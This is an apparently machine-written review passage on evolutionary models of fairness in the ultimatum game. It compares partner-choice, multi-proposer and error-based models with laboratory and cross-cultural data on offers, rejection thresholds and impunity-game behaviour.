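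Players meet at random, and chance decides who proposes. If the responder refuses, both return to the pool to find new partners. Neither knows which role they will have in the next meeting, so each expects half of the sum, whatever the usual offer is. If delay multiplies the value of a later deal by δ, a responder should refuse anything below δ/2, and proposers do best to offer exactly that. When delay reduces the value by 10 percent, the offer is 0.45 of the sum. As the loss from delay shrinks, the offer approaches an even split.

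In a population where everyone offers almost nothing, a player who refuses has an equal chance of being the proposer in the next meeting and keeping nearly everything. Rejecters can therefore spread among selfish players, where in most earlier models they die out. The limit of one half comes from this equal chance of proposing, whereas in the simulations of Nowak, Page and Sigmund it comes from a restriction on strategies.

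Debove and colleagues asked what happens if that chance is not equal. In the extreme case, a strong player always proposes to a weak one, while two weak players draw for the role. A weak player can still wait for another weak player and expect half. If x is the share of weak players, the rules of their analytical model imply that a strong player must offer a weak one

δx / [2(1 − δ(1 − x))].

| Value of a later deal, δ | All players equally strong | Half are weak | 5% are weak |
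|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

When players lose almost nothing by waiting, strength makes little difference even if weak partners are rare. When they lose a lot by waiting, a scarcity of weak partners ruins the weak players' bargaining position. In the simulations, the outcome depended on how quickly players found new partners compared with how long each partnership lasted. Offers to the weak rose from nothing to nearly half when this ratio was 100 to 1, but remained very low when it was 1 to 100.

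Debove and colleagues note that the result depends on strong players having power only within a meeting. If strong players could keep weak ones from cooperating with each other, the weak would lose the alternative they rely on. Strength in the model is also not heritable.

In a 2016 review, *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game*, the same three researchers sorted 36 models into six families and called for work on a wider and more realistic range of situations. One such situation is the division of something the two players produced together. In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, Debove, Baumard and André (2017) let some players produce twice as much as others. When changing partners was easy, the more productive player received two thirds of the joint product, and equally productive players received half each. When changing partners was hard, rewards stayed very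 low for everyone who had to accept another player's division. Partner choice therefore leads to equal splits only between players who have equally good alternatives.

### Several proposers at once

The argument depends on responders sometimes becoming proposers. If some people always propose and others always respond, a responder who leaves can expect only the next proposer's offer. Each proposer then needs to offer just a fraction δ of what the others offer, and offers shrink towards zero, even if waiting reduces payoffs only slightly.

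This changes if responders can compare offers. In *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, Krakovská, Hanel and Broom (2025) analyse a single round in which several proposers announce their offers and each responder picks one. If two responders pick the same proposer, chance decides which gets the deal, and a proposer whom nobody picks earns nothing. Some responders choose a lower offer because they would face more competition for the best one. Proposers therefore need not offer the whole sum, but they cannot offer almost nothing either.

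With two proposers and two responders, the equilibrium offer is exactly one half. In large markets it depends only on c, the number of proposers per responder, and equals

1 / [c(e^(1/c) − 1)].

| Proposers per responder | Equilibrium offer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.87 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.33 | 0.16 |

Krakovská and colleagues also simulated an evolving population with two to four players on each side, and the offers came close to the predicted values. The responders in this model have no acceptance threshold. They discipline a stingy proposer by choosing another, and they lose little by doing so because they already have another offer. If the responders coordinated so that each proposer got exactly one responder, offers would fall to zero, since no proposer would risk being left out.

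Even with equal numbers of proposers and responders, some players on each side fail to find a partner, so a responder earns about 0.37 on average, although the offers are 0.58. With 0.87 proposers per responder, both sides earn about 0.32. Krakovská and colleagues suggest that people may carry expectations of such earnings into two-player games and treat shares of this size as the least they should accept. The figures are close to acceptance thresholds in some experiments, but the model provides no evidence that people form their expectations this way.

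DeScioli (2013) raises a more general difficulty in a commentary on Baumard, André and Sperber's theory of morality, which relies on the partner-choice model. If fairness reflects what people could get elsewhere, supply and demand should determine what they consider fair. Yet people often regard prices in competitive markets as unfair. By the formula above, an offer of 0.16 is the normal outcome when three responders compete for each proposer, but many of those responders would presumably resent it. Partner choice may be better at explaining what people have to accept than what they think they deserve.

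### Where the later gain disappears

In a strictly one-shot and anonymous game, v is zero because the proposer never returns, no other partner is available, and nobody hears of the refusal. Debove and colleagues point out that, for this reason, their game is not strictly an ultimatum game. The models in this section can explain rejections in anonymous experiments only through habits carried over from daily life, an explanation that Fehr and Fischbacher doubt.

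Rejection also deters low offers less when the proposer has a good alternative. If a rejected proposer can expect u from someone else, the critical share of rejecters becomes (h − l)/(1 − l − u). With h = 0.5 and l = 0.1, it rises from 44 to 67 percent when u = 0.3. At u = 0.5 it reaches 100 percent, because the proposer can make the low offer and, if the responder refuses, still get half elsewhere. The responder may have no alternative at all, as when many workers compete for one employer. Debove and colleagues speculate that poor alternatives for the weaker side might help to explain inequality in some farming and herding societies, and under monopolies.

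## How the models compare with what people do

Most laboratory ultimatum games are one-shot and anonymous, so rejecting an offer brings no later gain, yet many responders still reject.

### Offers and rejections

In the first experiment (1982), Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze gave 21 pairs of students sums between 4 and 10 German marks. Seven of the proposers offered half, and the average offer was 37 percent. When the students played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent and responders rejected about a quarter of the offers.

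Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered an average of 40 percent of the money, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. Inexperienced players offered more. Responders rejected offers more often under the *strategy method*, in which they state in advance which offers they would accept. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2020) analysed about 20,000 observations from classroom experiments on trading and ultimatum bargaining, and found that responders accept even splits more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones.

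The 16 percent rejection rate understates how willing people are to reject, because most proposers avoid the offers that responders dislike. Akdeniz and van Veelen estimated the response to each offer from 1,496 decisions in studies where responders reacted to an actual offer, leaving out the games with the largest sums. In their fitted curve, a responder accepts a share x of the sum with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.035 − 7.463x)). The table compares the rejection rates from this curve with the critical share of rejecters when the high offer is one half.

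| Offer | Responders who reject | Rejecters needed to protect an even split | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 50% | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 44% | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 37.5% | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 29% | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 12% | 17% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 6% | | 0.47 |

People reject offers of 0.1 or less often enough to make an even split more profitable for the proposer, but they don't reject offers of 0.3 or 0.4 often enough to do so. An offer of 0.2 earns slightly more than an even split under the fitted curve, where 6 percent of responders reject even half, and slightly less if everyone accepts half, as the third column assumes. A selfish proposer who knew these rates would offer about a third of the sum and earn 0.54 on average. Offering 0.4 instead lowers the average earnings by only about 0.015 and cuts the risk of rejection from 20 to 12 percent, so the average proposer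 may be cautious rather than generous. The smooth curve would not show a jump in acceptance at exactly one half, but even if everyone accepted an even split, the proposer would earn only 0.5, which is still less than 0.54.

### Differences between societies

Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, ran the game in 15 populations on five continents, including nomadic foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and students in the United States. The sum to be split was about a day's local wage in most places, and proposers chose among offers in steps of 10 percent. Responders decided whether to accept each possible offer before hearing the actual one. Before playing, everyone had to work out correctly what each side would earn in test cases.

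Everywhere, responders rejected small offers more often than offers near one half, but the level of rejection differed greatly.

| Population | Average threshold (% of the sum) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Yasawa, Fiji | 6 | 13 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 7 | 5 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 17 | 17 |
| Emory University students, United States | 21 | 14 |
| Rural Missouri, United States | 28 | 20 |
| Maragoli, Kenya | 30 | 8 |
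| Gusii, Kenya | 38 | 6 |

In five societies, fewer than 15 percent of responders would reject an offer of 10 percent, and in four societies more than 60 percent would. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall share of 56.5 percent that Henrich and colleagues report. If the samples were of equal size, the average could not exceed 55.7 percent even if everyone in those four societies rejected the offer.

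A proposer would have earned the most by offering 10 percent in eight of the populations and 50 percent in two. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that actual offers in the cross-cultural studies are related to the offer that earns the most in each population. Models in which proposers adjust to responders predict this. The simulations with very weak selection do not, because their offers and thresholds drift almost independently.

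Differences between populations account for about 34 percent of the variation in thresholds. Adding each person's sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth raises the share explained to only 41.5 percent. In the simulations of Rand and colleagues, very weak selection with rare mutation puts nearly all the variation between populations, and frequent global mutation puts nearly all of it within them, so neither case matches the observed 34 percent.

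Henrich and colleagues attribute the pattern to local learning, through which groups settle on different cultural norms. These norms may in turn favour genes for learning and enforcing norms. Several models have more than one stable state. In the model of Gale and colleagues, the responders' initial thresholds largely determine the final offer. In the minigame with partial information about responders, the population can end up fair or selfish. Such models are compatible with the behaviour of both the Tsimane and the Gusii, but they do not explain why each society ended up where it did.

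### When the sums are large

In *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, Slonim and Roth (1998) varied the stakes by a factor of 25 in the Slovak Republic. Responders rejected less often when the stakes were higher, and proposers playing for large sums slowly lowered their offers as they gained experience. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found lower offers and fewer rejections with larger sums.

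The effect of high stakes on rejection is hard to test because proposers rarely make low offers when they have a lot to lose. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) used a design that elicited many low offers in Indian villages, with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. Responders were less likely to reject the same percentage offer when more money was at stake, and the rejection rate approached zero at the highest stakes.

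Lower rejection rates at higher stakes are a problem for models in which a responder's threshold is a fixed share of the sum, because such a responder rejects 10 percent of a day's wage and 10 percent of a year's wage equally readily. The lower rates do not show whether rejections come from errors or from a dislike of unfairness, because selfish people who sometimes err should err less when a mistake is expensive, and people who dislike unfair offers should accept them for enough money.

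### If rejecting never pays, low thresholds should be the most common

Rejection rates alone cannot separate the models, because many mechanisms produce the same average. Akdeniz and van Veelen therefore compare whole distributions of thresholds.

If rejecting never brings a benefit, a responder can only lose offers by raising their threshold. Suppose a quarter of proposers offer 0.2, a quarter offer 0.4 and half offer 0.5. A responder who accepts everything earns 0.40 on average, one with a threshold of 0.3 earns 0.35, and one with a threshold of 0.45 earns 0.25. If errors are unbiased, higher thresholds should therefore be rarer than lower ones.

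Quantal response equilibrium, introduced in the earlier discussion of errors, makes this argument precise. If players' precision λ is zero, they choose at random, and as λ grows the outcome approaches a Nash equilibrium. At intermediate values, each player responds to the other's actual behaviour, including the other's mistakes. Players can reach this equilibrium by repeatedly choosing what seems best against the current population, or by gradually shifting their choices towards what seems to earn more.

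In the logit version, the frequency of a threshold is proportional to the exponential of λ times its payoff. With λ = 8 and the offers above, a threshold of 0.3 should be about two thirds as common as a threshold of zero, and a threshold of 0.45 about 30 percent as common. Changing λ changes how steeply the frequencies fall as the threshold increases, but it never makes a higher threshold more common than a lower one.

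Akdeniz and van Veelen tested this on eight studies that used the strategy method, with 2,545 responders. Fewer responders have thresholds below 0.25 than between 0.25 and 0.5, and zero is far from being the most common threshold. This result does not depend mainly on the early experiments, because five of the studies, with 1,474 of the responders, appeared between 2016 and 2021.

Selfish responders who consider each offer separately and make logit errors should accept an offer of nothing half the time and every positive offer more often. In the fitted curve, however, acceptance is below one half for all offers under about 14 percent, and only 26 percent for an offer of nothing. Forcing the curve through one half at an offer of zero, as the selfish model requires, makes the fit significantly worse (p < 0.001). The forced curve puts acceptance of a 10 percent offer at 62 percent, compared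 with 43 percent without the restriction.

Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that the data rule out every model in which rejecting never brings a benefit, including those of Gale and colleagues and Rand and colleagues, as well as their own versions with local mutation. The same argument applies to evolved preferences. If a preference for rejecting only lowers fitness, stronger preferences should be rarer than weaker ones.

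### How strong the threshold test is

The test is strong evidence against unbiased errors, but it is weaker when nearly everyone offers half. Thresholds below one half then earn almost the same, so selection hardly favors one over another, and errors could spread them almost evenly up to one half. In that case, only a clear excess of higher thresholds would count against the model. Errors could also produce a peak if people carried over middling thresholds from everyday bargaining, though those habits would then be the real explanation.

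The shape of the distribution also varies between studies. Rand and colleagues note that the 1982 experiment found a single peak, while a 1997 study by Larrick and Blount found peaks at zero and one half. Two groups of responders, one selfish and one insisting on equality, would produce the second pattern, but a pooled distribution does not show whether a population contains such groups.

Societies differ even more. In the five where fewer than 15 percent of people rejected an offer of 10 percent, most people's thresholds must have been zero or 10 percent, as the models based on errors predict. The Gusii are a much clearer counterexample to those models than the pooled data. Their average threshold was 38 percent, with a standard deviation of 6, so at most about 4 percent of them can have had a threshold of 10 percent or less. A model of human behaviour has to allow for both patterns, and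 one in which rejecting never benefits the responder cannot produce the Gusii pattern without biased errors.

Akdeniz and van Veelen say that the test does not rule out commitment as an explanation. It also does not rule out the other benefits of rejecting, which may come from later offers, new partners or a relative advantage in small groups. It shows only that the models that fail are missing some benefit or some bias.

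A model by Zhang (2013), in *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game*, gets fair offers from quantal responses, but like the commitment models it depends on information about responders, because the proposer has to know what the responder demands. Two players repeatedly play a minigame whose two possible offers are the proposer's usual offer and the responder's demand. They begin by choosing at random and make fewer errors as they gain experience. Depending on the two amounts, pairs end either with the low offer accepted or with the high offer and a responder who would reject the low offer half the time. Across a population, the average offer rises when it is below 40 percent and then fluctuates between 40 and 50 percent. Zhang notes that in an anonymous game, the same kind of learning leads to the smallest offer and to responders who accept it.

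### An experiment on uncertainty

Rand and colleagues tested their model by looking at how people's surroundings relate to their choices. In the model, weaker selection raises both offers and thresholds, while more frequent mutation raises only offers. They interpret weak selection as difficulty in seeing who is successful, and mutation as inconsistency in other people's behaviour.

The experiment had 140 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each received 20 cents and played one game to split another 40 cents. Before learning whether they would make or receive the offer, they chose both an offer and the lowest offer they would accept. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how clear it was which people in their daily life were more or less successful, and how accurate first impressions are.

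| Survey answer | Offer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer who is successful | lower (−1.33 per point, p = 0.016) | lower (−1.10 per point, p = 0.029) |
| First impressions more accurate | lower (−1.24 per point, p = 0.031) | no clear difference (+0.29 per point, p = 0.57) |

The results match all four predictions, and controlling for age, sex, income, education and residence in the United States did not change them. But they only weakly support the evolutionary model. The sample is small, which could explain the absence of a clear effect on thresholds. The answers also measure how people see their surroundings today, not the conditions in which their strategies developed. Another possible explanation is that proposers who find strangers hard to predict offer more to avoid a rejection, whatever the cause of the responders' thresholds. The experiment also does not test the shape of the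 threshold distribution, where the model fails.

### Whether rejection is punishment

The models treat rejection as a way to harm or deter proposers who make low offers, but responders may have other reasons. Experiments that vary the proposer's responsibility for the offer, or what the proposer loses when it is rejected, can help separate these motives.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, kept the low offer fixed at 2 points out of 10 and changed the proposer's only alternative. When the alternative was to offer 5, 44 percent of responders rejected the low offer. The rejection rate was 27 percent when the alternative was to offer 8, 18 percent when the proposer had no real choice, and 9 percent when the alternative was to offer nothing. Blount (1995) similarly found that people accepted smaller offers when a chance device made them.

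Rejecting cost the responder 2 points in every version. Selfish responders who make random errors should therefore have rejected equally often in all of them, and so should responders who dislike only unequal outcomes. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite both studies as evidence against the idea that people simply bring a general dislike of inequality to the game. They add that commitment predicts that rejection depends on the proposer's responsibility, since only a proposer with a choice can respond to the threat of rejection. However, 18 percent of responders rejected when the proposer had no choice, which suggests that a dislike of the outcome still plays some part.

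*The Private Rejection of Unfair Offers and Emotional Commitment* (Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues, 2009) describes experiments with the *impunity game*, in which a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing but the proposer keeps their share. Between 30 and 40 percent of responders rejected unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the ultimatum game. The rate was about the same in a private version in which the proposer never learned of the rejection.

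These people were not punishing anyone, and their refusals made the outcome more unequal. Yamagishi and colleagues attribute this to emotions that commit people to turning down unfair treatment even when doing so achieves nothing. On this view, the commitment is useful over a lifetime because it preserves a reputation, but people still feel the emotion when nobody is watching. The ability to harm the proposer also matters, because people in the impunity game, where a refusal takes nothing from the proposer, reject offers about half as often.

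In a later paper, *Rejection of Unfair Offers in the Ultimatum Game Is No Evidence of Strong Reciprocity* (2012), Yamagishi and colleagues found no correlation between rejecting unfair offers and prosocial behaviour in the dictator game, the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma. They suggest that people reject to avoid accepting an inferior position. The fair type of the minigame, who both offers high and rejects low offers, may therefore be a poor description of most rejecters. But the correlation would also be absent if some rejecters were fair and others spiteful, as Brañas-Garza and colleagues found, because the two groups would cancel out.

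Some people punish unfairness that does not affect them. In another game, Henrich and colleagues gave a third player half as much money as the other two had to divide. The third player could pay a fifth of their own money to take 30 percent of the divided sum away from a proposer. About two thirds were willing to punish a proposer who gave nothing, with the share ranging from around 28 percent among the Tsimane and the Hadza to more than 90 percent among the Gusii and the Maragoli. Populations that punished more also gave more in the dictator game. This correlation is between societies, so it is compatible with the finding that individual rejecters are no more generous than others.

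### Offers that are too generous

In six of the 14 non-student populations, responders also rejected offers of more than half the sum, and did so more often as the offers rose. In two of these populations, about half or more of responders refused an offer of the entire sum. Henrich and colleagues found that neither education nor the number of examples a player needed before passing the test predicted these rejections, which suggests that confusion did not cause them.

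None of the threshold models allows responders to reject very generous offers, because they accept every offer above their minimum. Such a rejection is also the opposite of spite, since a responder who refuses 0.9 gives up 0.9 and costs the proposer only 0.1. If the refusal deters anything, it deters generosity. Anthropologists have suggested that large gifts in some New Guinea societies create debts or a subordinate position. If so, accepting has a later disadvantage, and refusing can be worthwhile for the same reason as rejecting a low offer when something better will follow. To represent this, the models would need a penalty for accepting that rises with the size of the offer.

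### What each explanation predicts

The next table compares the explanations' predictions for a single anonymous game and for the impunity game. Most of the models do not discuss the impunity game, so the predictions for it extend the models' logic.

| Explanation | Thresholds in one anonymous game | Rejections when the proposer loses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish responders who make errors | lowest thresholds most common | as many as in the ultimatum game |
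| Deliberate reputation-building | zero, since nobody learns of the decision | none in private |
| Emotional commitment | above zero if others can sometimes recognise it | some may remain |
| Spite in groups of N competitors | about 1/N | none |
| Habits from finding other partners | close to what people could get elsewhere | as many as in the ultimatum game |
| Observed | often between 0.25 and 0.5, but near zero in some societies | about half as many |

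Emotional commitment fits people's behavior best, though partly because it makes looser predictions than the other models: it does not specify how many rejections should remain in the impunity game or how high thresholds should be. Spite would explain a threshold of 0.3 only in groups of about three, and it gives no reason to refuse when the proposer loses nothing. People probably have more than one motive, since they reject the same unfair offer at different rates depending on whether rejecting hurts the proposer and whether the proposer had a choice.

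### Learning in the laboratory and evolution

In repeated experiments, players can adjust, as strategies do in the models, but the results depend a lot on the design. Most evolutionary models assume that everyone plays both roles. In *Equal status in Ultimatum Games promotes rational sharing*, participants played both roles for 70 rounds, each with four partners. Offers started at around half of the sum, but in the second half of the experiment they averaged 19 percent with fixed partners and 13 percent with changing ones. Thresholds averaged about 10 percent throughout with fixed partners, and fell from about 10 to 5 percent with changing ones. In an earlier experiment by the same group, players with fixed partners kept one role, and offers in the later rounds averaged 43 percent.

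About half of the responders accepted any positive offer in the first round, so playing both roles changed their behaviour before they had learned anything from the game. Low thresholds were the most common in this setting, which is the closest to the models. Offers exceeded thresholds in 76 percent of choices with fixed partners and 84 percent with changing ones, which is evidence against models that make the two equal.

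Carpenter and Matthews (2005), in *No Switchbacks*, tested the learning rule behind the replicator equation of Gale and colleagues. Ninety-six students played that model's minigame for 20 rounds, keeping their role but changing partners. Play was less fair than in the model's fair state, where every proposer offers high. Carpenter and Matthews attribute the difference to the original rule's assumption that a dissatisfied player copies someone at random and so may end up with the same strategy again. Their own rule requires the player to switch.

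This change removes both stable outcomes of the replicator equation. If proposers' aspirations are spread evenly between 0 and 3 and responders' between 0 and 2, rejecters are dissatisfied twice as often as acceptors, so the population settles where a third of responders reject. High and low offers then earn the same, and half of proposers make each. Carpenter and Matthews find that this rule predicts the students' play better than the standard one. Rejecters survive because disappointed acceptors keep becoming rejecters, even though rejecting earns less. A mixture of fair and unfair offers in a short experiment can therefore reflect how people respond to disappointment, even if they have no evolved taste for fairness.

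Twenty or 70 rounds of learning are also too few to stand in for the long periods over which strategies or preferences evolve. Participants bring norms with them, and experimenters see only where they start and how they adjust. The same thresholds could come from genes, customs or personal experience. *Heritability of Ultimatum Game Responder Behavior* (Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues, 2007) compared identical and fraternal twins in Sweden and attributed more than 40 percent of the variation in responders' behaviour to genetic differences. That estimate covers variation within one society, so it does not explain why Gusii responders demand six times as much as those in Yasawa. It also cannot show whether rejecting unfair offers increased anyone's reproductive success.
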